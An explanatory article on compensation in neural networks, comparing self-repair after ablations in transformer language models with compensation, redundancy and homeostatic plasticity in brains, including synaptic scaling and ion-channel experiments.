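# Compensation in neural networks: how brains and language models offset interventions on their parts

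## Interventions and two ways to measure a part's effect

Compensation in a neural network is a change in one part of the network that offsets an experimenter's intervention on another part. The network may be a brain, whose parts are nerve cells and the areas they form, or an artificial network such as a language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues. Experimenters remove or silence parts of both kinds of network to find out what the parts do. In both, they have sometimes found that an output barely changes after they remove a part that clearly contributes to it.

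GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, should continue the words "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three small units inside the model, called name-mover heads, help raise the score of that name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, but the lead of "Mary" over "John" changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. They attribute this to eight other heads that contribute more once the three are gone.

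The best-known case in brains concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), whose firing looks like a running tally of evidence while an animal makes a choice. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016, *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*) silenced LIP in macaques that were judging the direction of moving dots and found no effect on their choices, which could mean that the tally is a by-product. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*) silenced about one and a half times as much tissue and did find a bias, which faded over a few hundred trials even though the neurons stayed silent. They suspect that the earlier experiment left many of the relevant neurons working, and that these compensated quickly.

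### Why researchers intervene

An experimenter intervenes on a part by setting its activity to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes. Recording cannot replace intervention. A neuron may fire in step with a decision because it drives the decision or because it receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere, and the recordings could look the same. Silencing the neuron should distinguish the two cases. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* sets out the usual logic, in which activating a circuit shows whether it is sufficient for a behaviour and inhibiting it shows whether it is necessary.

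In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca linked speech production to a damaged area in the left frontal cortex of a patient with speech defects. Experimenters have since also inactivated brain areas with drugs, cooling and optogenetics, which uses light to switch off genetically modified neurons within a fraction of a second. According to *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, much of what neuroscientists know about the functions of cortical areas comes from such loss-of-function studies. However, in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) found that inactivating the auditory cortex gives widely varying results. They list differences in species, task, method and exact site among the possible reasons.

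Some of the trouble would remain even if every experimenter used the same method. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a very small artificial network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and then removed its neurons one at a time. Removing the neuron they labelled 0 had almost no effect on the score. But when they averaged each neuron's contribution over removals of many different combinations of neurons, neuron 0 was the most influential. Cutting only its connection to itself also did more damage than cutting any other connection. The connection weights stayed fixed throughout, so relearning cannot explain the discrepancy. Compensation need not be the explanation either, because neuron 0 also received a connection that on average lowered the score, and removing the whole neuron removed both the helpful and the harmful connection.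 The experimenters could learn very little about what the neuron did from the near-zero effect of removing it alone.

Researchers on language models call their version of the lesion an ablation, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explicitly compares ablations to lesion studies. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, name three lines of work that infer a part's contribution from ablations: finding the circuit behind a behaviour, attributing an output to particular parts, and checking whether a model has really unlearned something. Models are much easier to experiment on than animals, although their parts have no obvious meaning. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the experimenter knows every connection exactly, can read every internal value at once and can repeat an intervention as often as necessary.

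### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and each layer of the network reads it and adds something to it. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues the stream after layer *l* is

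zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where aˡ is the output of an attention layer and mˡ the output of an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working side by side, each of which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Nothing in this scheme overwrites anything. A later layer can cancel an earlier one's output only by adding its opposite.

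After the last layer, the model divides the stream by σ, a measure of the vector's overall size, in a step called the final normalisation. It then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A last step turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers usually subtract the average logit before comparing runs.

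Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, as long as σ stays fixed. We can therefore pass a single head's output through the unembedding to see how much that head adds to the score of "Mary". But σ depends on the whole stream, so removing one head slightly rescales what all the others contribute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count this rescaling as a separate source of compensation.

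### What to put in place of the missing part

The rest of the model needs a vector from every component, so an ablation has to supply one. Zero ablation supplies a vector of zeros. Mean ablation supplies the component's average output over a set of texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, computes this average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation supplies the component's output on another text, drawn at random.

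These ablations can give quite different estimates of the same component's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 to the correct logit on three texts. On the third text, zero ablation removes the full 2.5. Mean ablation leaves the average of 2.0 in place and removes 0.5. Resample ablation removes 1.0 or 0.5, depending on which of the other two texts is drawn. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) states that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation.

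Most of the objections are to setting a component's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that a zero where zeros rarely occur can itself act as a strong signal to later components. Because all components share the residual stream, zeroing even an irrelevant one may push relevant ones outside their normal range, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes. This is a serious problem for studying compensation, because a later component may seem to be responding to the loss of the zeroed component when it is actually responding to an unusual input.

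McGrath and colleagues regard resample ablation as probably the most principled choice, since every replacement is a value that the component produces on some text. But it is noisy, so they had to average the effects of replacements from 15 other prompts. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, the practical versions of mean ablation often failed to distinguish important groups of heads from unimportant ones. Ahmad and colleagues make a more basic criticism of all three methods. Each removes a different amount of the component's signal, and the experimenter doesn't control that amount because it depends on the data.

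### Direct effect and total effect

After choosing a replacement value, the experimenter must decide whether later components can respond to the ablation. If they can, the change in the output is the total effect of the ablation. If the experimenter holds them at their values from the undisturbed run, only the ablated component's own contribution changes, and the change in the output is the direct effect.

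McGrath and colleagues write both definitions in the notation of causal inference. Let u be the input text, Y the output of interest (here one logit) and Z the output of the component, which equals z in the undisturbed run. The expression do(Z = z′) means that the experimenter sets Z to z′ by force. The total effect is then

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

For the direct effect, let M stand for all the other internal values of the network and m(u) for what they were in the undisturbed run:

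DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

In both lines, the second term is the ordinary logit, since z is the value the component takes anyway. The formulas differ only in the clause that holds M fixed.

Measuring a total effect requires a second run of the model with the replacement in place. The direct effect takes less compute because the logit is a sum. One subtracts the component's original output from its replacement, divides by the original σ and applies the unembedding. Only a component at the token position where the model makes the prediction can have a direct effect, since components at earlier positions can affect the prediction only through an attention head.

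In a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that a component's direct effect was usually larger than its total effect. They had expected the total effect to be larger, since ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also deprive later components of input they depend on.

Direct and total effects cannot be compared this way in a living brain. An experimenter who silences LIP cannot hold every other neuron at its earlier value, and local damage also affects distant areas, a phenomenon neurologists call diaschisis. Inactivation studies therefore measure only total effects. When such a study finds no effect, that result alone does not show whether the area contributed nothing or whether something else compensated for its loss.

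### Measuring self-repair

Compensation within a single run of a trained model goes by the name of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it by subtraction:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct effect)

They use "direct effect" to mean the contribution that a head makes to the logit, which is positive for a helpful head. The definitions above use it to mean the *change* in that contribution. Under those definitions, the formula is total effect minus direct effect. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

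A slightly larger example shows where the repaired amount comes from. Suppose a primary component writes 2.0 to a logit, a backup writes 0.3 and the rest of the model writes 0.5, with σ fixed. The experimenter zero-ablates the primary, first holding the backup at its old value and then leaving it free to change.

| | Intact | Primary ablated, backup held | Primary ablated, backup free |
|---|---|---|---|
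| Primary | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The direct effect is 0.8 − 2.8 = −2.0, and the total effect is 2.2 − 2.8 = −0.6. Self-repair is therefore −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, which equals the rise in the backup's contribution and offsets 70% of the loss. An experimenter who looked only at the total effect would credit the primary with 0.6 logits, less than a third of what it contributes in the intact model.

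Real figures can come close to these. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, damaged ten heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, by quantising them, which means storing their weights at a much lower precision. On the same kind of two-name sentence as in the GPT-2 case, the heads' combined direct contribution to the correct name's lead fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead itself shrank by only 0.54. The difference of 1.16 logits, about 68% of the loss, is self-repair under another name. The quantisation was deliberately crude, so this figure is weak evidence of how models behave when they are compressed well.

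Self-repair can also be negative. If the backup in the example had depended on the primary and stopped contributing when the primary was ablated, the logit would have dropped by 2.3, and the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair. If the response instead exceeds the loss, the ablation raises the correct logit.

Expressing repair as a percentage of direct effect can mislead when the direct effect is small. If a component contributes only 0.02 to a logit, an incidental shift of 0.1 elsewhere counts as 500% repair, and a few such cases can dominate an average. To limit this problem, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect was largest and clipped each percentage to between 0 and 100. They warn that these choices affect the final figures.

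The formula also adds up every change outside the ablated component, including the change in σ, so it cannot be used to identify which component was responsible. It suits only components that write directly to the logits. A head that mainly prepares information for later heads may have a direct effect near zero, and subtracting that from the total effect leaves roughly the total effect.

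## Compensation, redundancy, degeneracy and homeostasis told apart

A network may keep its output after losing a part because another part changed to make up for the loss, because a second part was already doing the same job, or because a regulating loop detected a deviation and corrected it. Researchers call these cases compensation, redundancy, degeneracy or homeostasis, often loosely. The terms imply different things about what happened after the loss, so we can test whether a given case fits the term applied to it.

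### What counts as compensation

Research on the ageing brain offers unusually explicit criteria for compensation. Older adults often show more brain activity than younger ones during the same task, and some researchers have called the extra activity compensation without further evidence. Cabeza, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive neuroscience of healthy aging*, set two conditions for using the term. There must be a gap between the person's neural resources and the task's demands, and the extra activity must improve performance. They compare this to reading glasses, which compensate only if the reader's eyesight is inadequate and the glasses help.

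The second condition rules out some real cases. In people with mild cognitive impairment, which can precede Alzheimer's disease, the hippocampus (a structure important for memory) is sometimes unusually active during a task. Cabeza and colleagues cite a study in which low doses of an antiepileptic drug reduced this activity and improved memory, so the extra activity seems to have been harmful, at least in those patients.

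The most common way to test whether extra brain activity helps is to correlate it with performance, but this can mislead. People with the most brain atrophy may need the most extra activity and still perform worst, so the correlation across everyone can be negative even if the activity helps. Disrupting the active region is a more direct test. In one study that Cabeza and colleagues describe, magnetic stimulation of the right prefrontal cortex impaired memory retrieval at any age, while stimulation of the left impaired it only in older adults. The left region appears to contribute to retrieval only in the older group.

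For an experimenter's intervention, the criteria are that another part changes, that the intervention causes the change, and that the change offsets at least some of the intervention's effect. The first two are easy to check in a language model by running the same text with and without the ablation. The experimenter can check the third by holding the changed part at its pre-ablation value during the ablation and seeing whether the output moves further. Gong and colleagues use logic similar to the stimulation study's when they rank heads by how much more damage removing them does once the primary heads are gone. They also show that measuring individual heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

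Cabeza and colleagues distinguish three forms of compensation. In upregulation, the usual process becomes more active. In selection, older people use a process that younger people also have but don't normally use for that task. In reorganisation, a new mechanism develops, as when right-hemisphere regions begin to support language after a stroke in the left hemisphere. They also mention a narrow definition under which only reorganisation counts as compensation. A model with fixed weights cannot develop a new mechanism, so its self-repair can count as compensation only in the broad sense.

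### Redundancy and degeneracy

Redundancy and degeneracy describe how a system is built, whether or not anyone disturbs it. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* gives a twin-engine boat as an example of redundancy, because it has the same structure twice, and a boat with sails and oars as an example of degeneracy, because different structures can propel it. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They argue that it occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. In the genetic code, for instance, several codons can specify the same amino acid. In *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, two simulated neural circuits with different ion-channel and synapse properties produce the same rhythm.

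Neither redundancy nor degeneracy requires anything to change after a loss. If one of a boat's two engines fails and the other keeps running at the same throttle, the boat slows down and nothing has compensated. The helmsman can compensate through a redundant part by opening the throttle of the working engine, or the crew can compensate through a degenerate part by hoisting a sail.

Suppose that a system has two identical parts, A and B, which each produce 4, and that it adds their outputs and divides by 2. Removing A lowers the system's output from 4 to 2. The output falls only halfway to zero because B was already supplying the other half, so there has been no compensation. Now suppose that the system divides by the number of working parts. Removing A changes the divisor from 2 to 1, and the output stays at 4. This is compensation, even though B still produces 4, because the change in the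 divisor offsets the loss. The final normalisation of a transformer can have a similar effect when an ablation changes its divisor, σ.

An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Suppose inputs A and B are both 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1 and the other input unchanged, so each has a total effect of zero without any compensation. Removing both changes the output to 0. Ahmad and colleagues note that this kind of redundancy can hide components from methods that search for circuits by corrupting one part at a time. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, and overdetermination complicates causal claims even when nothing adapts.

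The OR gate becomes a case of compensation if it is rewired so that B stays at 0 while A is 1 and switches to 1 when A goes to 0. Removing A still leaves the output at 1, but if the experimenter also holds B at 0, the output drops to 0. An experimenter who removes only A and watches only the output can't tell the two gates apart.

### A toy equation with two solutions

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate two ways in which a later component can cancel the effect of an ablation. An early component x copies the input u, and a later component f can depend on both x and u:

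y = x + f(x, u), where x = u in the intact network

They ask what f must be for the output y to stay the same when the experimenter sets x to 0. One solution, which they call erasure, is f = −x. The other, which they call self-repair, is f = 0 when x = u and f = u otherwise. The table shows both for u = 2, along with a weaker form of erasure, f = −x/2. As before, compensation is the total effect minus the direct effect.

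| Rule for f | Intact network | y with x = 0, f held | y with x = 0, f free | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, f = −x | x = 2, f = −2, y = 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair | x = 2, f = 0, y = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half erasure, f = −x/2 | x = 2, f = −1, y = 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Full erasure and self-repair get the same score, 2, but only self-repair preserves a nonzero output. In half erasure, the output falls from 1 to 0, so none of it survives, yet by the formula compensation offset half of the direct effect, because the change in f kept the output from falling to −1. A figure of 50% self-repair therefore does not mean that half of a function survived. The change in f still meets the criteria for compensation, since the ablation caused it and it opposed the loss. But it fits poorly with the three forms that Cabeza and colleagues describe, which all involve recruiting a process, whereas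 here a component stops opposing one.

The two solutions also need different information. Erasure needs only x, since f writes the opposite of x. Self-repair also needs u, which f must get from another source once x is gone. The residual stream can be that source, because information that an ablated head would have read may still be there for a later head to read. In that sense, self-repair depends on redundant information even when no other head is a copy of the ablated one.

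McGrath and colleagues' self-repair rule works like a switch, and it restores the output exactly only when x is set to 0. If the experimenter sets x to 1, f still rises to 2 and y overshoots to 3. The rule f = u − x would keep y at 2 for any x. It differs from full erasure only by u, which is constant for a given input, so the two rules produce the same *change* in f after any ablation of x. The value of f in the intact network distinguishes them, since it is 0 under f = u − x and −2 under erasure. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair is the release of an opposition already present before the ablation. If they are right, the response is still compensation as defined here, but it is not a reaction to damage as such.

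### Feedback and set points

Homeostasis, in the strict sense, requires a feedback loop and a set point. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, divides such a loop into a regulated variable, a sensor that measures it, a comparator that checks the reading against the set point, and an effector that corrects the difference. In a heated room these are the temperature, the thermometer, the thermostat and the furnace. If someone opens a window in winter, the temperature falls below the thermostat's setting and the thermostat starts the furnace. The room then warms until the thermostat switches the furnace off.

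The furnace's heat reaches the thermometer, which closes the loop. As Billman points out, the loop must also contain an odd number of inverse links, or it would amplify a disturbance. This loop has one, since a higher temperature leads to less heating. The furnace's response is compensation because it offsets the effect of the open window. The room has only one furnace, so compensation does not require a spare copy.

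A set point is harder to establish than a feedback loop. In the alternative "balance point" model described in *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point*, a level settles where opposing processes balance, without any target. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes even the textbook cases of blood calcium and glucose. The water in a leaking bucket under a running tap settles where the leak equals the inflow, but if someone opens the tap further, it settles at a higher level and stays there. A thermostat brings the room back to roughly the same temperature despite any disturbance the furnace can handle. A return to the same value after lasting disturbances of different sizes is therefore better evidence of a set point than stability alone.

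A single forward pass of a transformer has no such loop. Suppose an experimenter ablates a head in layer 10 and a backup in layer 20 contributes more as a result. The backup's output goes only to later layers, and the backup doesn't run again to adjust its response if the first one was too small. Later layers may correct some of the remaining effect, but each of them also runs only once. McGrath and colleagues rely on this one-way structure in their measurements, since a layer that is not downstream of an ablation must give the same output as before. They describe late MLP layers as having a "negative-feedback" effect, but those layers oppose an earlier signal without sending anything back to its source.

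Self-repair is closer to what Billman calls feedforward regulation. In his example, a window sensor starts the furnace as soon as someone opens the window, before the room cools. Similarly, a later head in a transformer can respond to a change in the residual stream before the model produces logits. Billman counts feedforward regulation among the mechanisms of homeostasis, so self-repair might qualify under his broader usage if it served to keep some quantity stable. It does not meet the strict definition, because nothing in the forward pass compares the final output with a target and corrects any remaining error.

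### Three timescales

Generating text creates a feedback loop, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. Suppose an experimenter steers the model by adding a vector at a middle layer. The steering changes which words the model writes, and on later passes those words change what reaches that same layer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupts itself and returns to the topic while the steering continues. These explicit restarts occurred at a rate of 3.8%. They are consistent with feedback through the text, but do not establish a set point. To establish one, an experimenter would want to see the model return to the same topic after steering of different strengths and in different directions.

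Further training adds a slower loop, in which the model's errors change its weights and the new weights change its next outputs. This loop has something like a set point for the output probabilities. With the usual training loss, the average gradient on a token's logit in a given context is p − q, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the token and q is how often the token follows that context in the training text. Training therefore lowers the logit when p is above q and raises it when p is below q. The loss does not require a damaged component to regain its former activity, so training may restore the output in any way that works.

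Researchers can add a separate loop that regulates the activity inside an artificial network. *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (2026) defines a neuron's activity as the standard deviation of its state across a batch of images. After a forward pass, the loop checks a random subset of neurons. If a neuron's activity is below the average for the input layer, the loop strengthens some of that neuron's incoming connections. Gradient descent can train the same connections for the task at the same time. Ordinary language-model training includes no such loop.

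All three timescales have rough counterparts in brains. Cabeza and colleagues write that compensatory recruitment can happen within seconds, so it is the nearest match to self-repair in a single pass. A speaker who notices a slip and corrects it mid-sentence resembles a model that recovers while writing. Reorganisation after a stroke and synaptic scaling resemble further training. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), in synaptic scaling a neuron adjusts the overall strength of its excitatory synapses after a sustained change in its firing, while largely preserving their relative strengths.

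The analogy between brains and language models is weakest for a single forward pass. Brain areas commonly send signals to each other in both directions, so the effect of silencing one area can return to it within a fraction of a second, and even a very fast response may involve feedback. Brains also learn while they act. When the macaques' choice bias faded over a few hundred trials with LIP still silenced, we can't tell from their choices alone whether they were using existing pathways differently or changing their synapses. In a language model, an experimenter can rule out weight changes by keeping the weights fixed.

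Training and synaptic scaling also regulate different things. Training adjusts weights throughout the network in response to errors in the model's output, whereas synaptic scaling responds to the activity of an individual neuron. A retrained model can therefore recover its behaviour even if none of its components returns to its old activity. Synaptic scaling can restore a neuron's usual firing rate while the animal's behaviour remains impaired.

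## How nerve cells hold their activity near a set point

Synaptic scaling is one of several ways nerve cells correct activity that has stayed too high or too low. A cell can also change its ion channels, the pores in its membrane that let charged particles through. The conductance of a channel type measures how easily current passes through all the channels of that type, and changing it makes the cell easier or harder to excite. Such corrections can return activity to its earlier level even while the disturbance continues. Integral feedback is a common explanation for this.

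### Integral feedback

Let A be a neuron's firing rate, A\* its target rate and g the strength of its synapses. Under integral feedback, g changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the target and the actual rate:

dg/dt = k(A\* − A)

The constant k sets the speed of the correction. When the neuron fires below its target rate, A\*, g rises, and when it fires above that rate, g falls, so g stays constant only at A\*. If the neuron settles under a constant disturbance, it therefore settles at A\*, however large the disturbance, as long as g can change enough to offset it.

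Suppose that a neuron's firing rate A is its synaptic strength g times its input I, and that its target is 5 spikes per second. At first g is 1 and I is 5. Closing an eye then halves the input to 2.5 for as long as the eye stays shut. With k = 0.2 and one correction a day, the neuron recovers as follows.

| Day | Strength g | Firing rate | Error | Correction to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.500 | 2.500 | +0.500 |
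| 1 | 1.50 | 3.750 | 1.250 | +0.250 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.375 | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| Eventually | 2.00 | 5.000 | 0 | 0 |

The error halves every day, and g ends at 2, which exactly offsets the halved input.

A neuron that responded only to its present error would not fully recover. Under the rule g = 1 + 0.2(A\* − A), for example, the rate settles at 3.33, because g can stay above 1 only while some error remains. Under integral feedback, g is its starting value plus k times the sum of all past errors, so the extra strength remains after the error is gone. Training a language model is similar in that each weight holds the running total of its past corrections.

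The stored correction makes the rate too high when the input returns to normal. If the eye reopens when g is 2, the rate jumps to 10 and stays above the target until g comes down. Corrections that are too strong can also overshoot the target. With k = 1, the first daily correction would take the rate from 2.5 to 8.75, which is further from the target than before.

Integral feedback fails if the quantity it adjusts reaches a limit. If g cannot exceed 1.6, the rate stays at 4. It also fails if the sensor measures the wrong variable. A neuron that regulates the amount of transmitter it receives may restore that amount and still fire at the wrong rate.

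### Synaptic scaling in cultured neurons

Synapses occasionally release a single packet of transmitter without a nerve impulse. The packet causes a tiny current in the receiving cell, called a miniature excitatory postsynaptic current (mEPSC), whose size is a measure of synaptic strength. *How voltage-gated calcium channels gate forms of homeostatic synaptic plasticity* describes experiments in which researchers kept cultured rodent neurons in various drugs for more than 48 hours. Tetrodotoxin (TTX), which stops neurons from firing, made the mEPSCs larger. So did CNQX, which blocks AMPA receptors, one of the main receptor types for the excitatory transmitter glutamate. Bicuculline, which blocks inhibition and so increases firing, made the mEPSCs smaller.

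When inhibition was blocked, cortical neurons fired faster at first, but over 48 hours their firing rates returned close to normal, as integral feedback predicts. The TTX result is weaker evidence for integral feedback. It shows that synapses respond to prolonged silence, but it cannot show that this response restores firing, because neurons in TTX cannot fire however strong their synapses become.

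In *Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling Via Synaptic Trafficking of Ca2+-Permeable AMPA Receptors*, researchers kept mouse cortical neurons for 48 hours in TTX, a toxin that blocks action potentials. The average miniature excitatory postsynaptic current (mEPSC) rose about 42%, from 19.68 to 28.01 picoamperes, but mEPSCs did not become more frequent. When the researchers then blocked a subtype of AMPA receptor that lets calcium through, the average fell to 21.31 or 18.50 picoamperes, depending on the drug. The neurons had apparently strengthened their synapses by adding receptors of this subtype.

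The increase was also multiplicative, meaning strong and weak synapses grew by the same factor. A 10-picoampere synapse would grow to about 14 picoamperes, and a 20-picoampere synapse to about 28, so the second would still be twice as strong. If synapses store learning in their relative strengths, a neuron could scale them this way without erasing what the animal has learned.

Neurons in a living brain may not scale all their synapses by a single factor. In *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade*, researchers used TTX to block activity in the hippocampus of living animals. Excitatory miniature currents increased in juveniles, and inhibitory ones increased in both juveniles and adults. But when the researchers scaled the enlarged currents back down by a single factor, the distributions still differed from those of untreated animals. The stronger inhibition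 is also hard to reconcile with homeostasis, since it would reduce firing further once the block ended.

Later experiments on cultures cast doubt on whether firing is the variable that neurons regulate. If scaling served to restore firing, a greater loss of firing should cause more scaling. *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* compared 24 hours of TTX, which abolished firing, with 24 hours of CNQX, which reduced it only moderately. The mEPSCs grew by nearly the same amount, to 146.8% of normal in TTX and 142.9% in CNQX. The paper concluded that excitatory synapses scale in response to lost transmission.

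Inhibitory synapses seem to respond to a different signal. *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* (2024) found that both drugs weakened inhibitory synapses in mouse cultures and traced this to the change in firing. In cultures treated with CNQX, the overall firing rate fell for about six hours and then recovered over the rest of the day, although some cultures recovered very little. Stronger AMPA synapses can hardly explain the recovery, because the drug blocked AMPA receptors throughout. Inhibitory scaling is therefore a better candidate for a feedback loop that regulates firing.

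### Firing rates after an eye is closed

Cell cultures cannot show whether neurons return to a set point in an animal that is moving, sleeping and learning. In *Firing Rate Homeostasis in Visual Cortex of Freely Behaving Rodents*, Hengen, Lambo and colleagues (2013) recorded from the visual cortex for nine days, during which they closed one eye. Firing was lowest on the second day of closure and returned to baseline two to three days later, while the eye was still shut. Miniature excitatory postsynaptic currents (mEPSCs) also changed.

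Integral feedback fits the recovery but not the slow decline, because in the example above the rate is lowest immediately after the eye closes. Some other process must have kept reducing cortical activity for two days, possibly the ordinary weakening of synapses that have lost their usual input.

An average can return to baseline without any individual neuron doing so. Hengen, Torrado Pacheco and colleagues (2016) therefore followed individual neurons in rats and found that each one returned to its own earlier rate. The neurons recovered only while the animals were awake and active, so k in the equation was close to zero during sleep.

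In later recordings, reopening the eye pushed firing above baseline, much as the stored correction does in the example. Firing then fell back to each neuron's own set point, this time during sleep. This return from both above and below suggests a set point more than a balance point.

In other experiments, many neurons did not return to their earlier activity. In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo* (2015), Barnes, Sammons and colleagues removed an eye from adult mice and tracked individual cells in the visual cortex by imaging their calcium, which rises when a cell fires. Only a fraction of the excitatory neurons recovered their activity, and the inhibitory neurons didn't recover at all. The excitatory neurons that recovered had tended to be active together before the operation. In cultured hippocampal networks, the overall distribution of firing rates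 recovered after an increase in inhibition, but individual neurons did not return to their earlier rates.

These results can both be true, since the animals differed in species and age, and removing an eye is more drastic than closing it. But they leave open whether the brain generally regulates the activity of each neuron or of a group of neurons. This matters when an experimenter silences part of a group, because the remaining neurons could restore the group's activity while each fired at an unusual rate.

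### Transmitter release at the fly's neuromuscular junction

Compensation at a synapse can be much faster than scaling. At the junction between a fruit fly's motor nerve and its muscle, the nerve releases packets of glutamate, and the muscle's response depends on how many packets the nerve releases and how strongly the muscle responds to each one. Frank, Kennedy and colleagues found that blocking the muscle's glutamate receptors makes the nerve release more glutamate within minutes (*Mechanisms Underlying the Rapid Induction and Sustained Expression of Synaptic Homeostasis*, 2006).

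*MCTP is an ER-resident calcium sensor that stabilizes synaptic transmission* reports that a low dose of the toxin philanthotoxin roughly halves the muscle's response to a single packet of neurotransmitter, and the response to a nerve impulse falls with it. Over the next ten minutes, the response to an impulse returns to its original size, although the response to one packet remains halved. Assuming for simplicity that the voltages add, 40 packets of 1 millivolt each produce a response of 40 millivolts. After the toxin, the same 40 packets produce 20 millivolts, so the nerve must release 80 packets to restore the original response.

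*An ArfGAP-dependent signaling modulates synaptic plasticity via IP3-regulated calcium release* (2026) reproduced the effect. In control flies, the toxin raised the number of packets per impulse by about 63%, and the muscle's response to an impulse was indistinguishable from that in untreated flies. A 63% increase would fully offset a 39% fall in the response to each packet.

Frank and colleagues found that the increase in release can begin without nerve impulses or new protein synthesis. Without impulses, the junction cannot be comparing the muscle's response to them with a target, although the precision of the correction suggests such a comparison. The change in the response to spontaneously released packets is enough to start the correction. In Billman's terms, this first step is closer to feedforward regulation than to feedback, although a feedback loop might refine the correction later.

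A homeostatic correction should also disappear when the disturbance ends. This is difficult to test in flies with a deleted receptor gene, because the experimenter cannot restore the gene. *Homeostatic control of Drosophila neuromuscular junction function* describes how researchers instead gave flies a gene for a faulty receptor subunit and used temperature to control when it was active. At the neuromuscular junction of mice, experimenters have directly observed the correction both start and reverse rapidly.

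### Compensation for a changed ion channel

A neuron can offset a change in one of its currents by changing another current that has the opposite effect. MacLean, Zhang and colleagues (2003), in *Activity-Independent Homeostasis in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, studied this in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements. They injected neurons with RNA for Shal, a protein that forms potassium channels. This greatly increased the current through these channels, I_A, which tends to hold back firing, but the neurons' firing hardly changed.

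A second current, I_h, which promotes firing, had increased in proportion to I_A. When MacLean and colleagues blocked I_h with a drug, the effects of the extra I_A appeared, so the rise in I_h had been offsetting them.

Integral feedback would explain the result if the extra I_A had first reduced firing and the lower firing had then raised I_h. To test this, MacLean and colleagues injected RNA for a mutant Shal that forms no working channels, and I_h still rose. The mutant protein added no current that could reduce firing, so the neurons must have been responding to the protein itself or its RNA. They had compensated for the usual effect of more Shal even though that effect was absent.

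Experiments on mutant fruit flies also suggest that neurons regulate more than their activity, because two mutations with the same effect on excitability triggered different responses. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* compared flies that lacked the Shal protein with flies that had the protein but not the current it normally carries. Firing remained stable in both. The flies without the protein increased the expression of other ion-channel genes, including *slo*, *Shab* and *Shaker*, and this increase depended on Krüppel, a protein that regulates genes. In the flies that lacked only the current, the expression of these genes did not change, so something else must have kept their firing stable.

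In genetic compensation, changes in the expression of other genes make up for a mutation. This complicates the interpretation of a knockout, which permanently disables a gene, and its comparison with a knockdown, which leaves the gene intact but reduces the amount of RNA or protein made from it. If the knockout triggers compensation and the knockdown does not, the knockdown can do more damage even though it leaves some of the protein in place. An experimenter who saw only the healthy knockout might wrongly conclude that the gene was unimportant. The fly experiment compared two mutations and did not include a knockdown, but it shows that the response can depend on how an experimenter eliminates a current as well as on the loss itself.

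### Many settings for one rhythm

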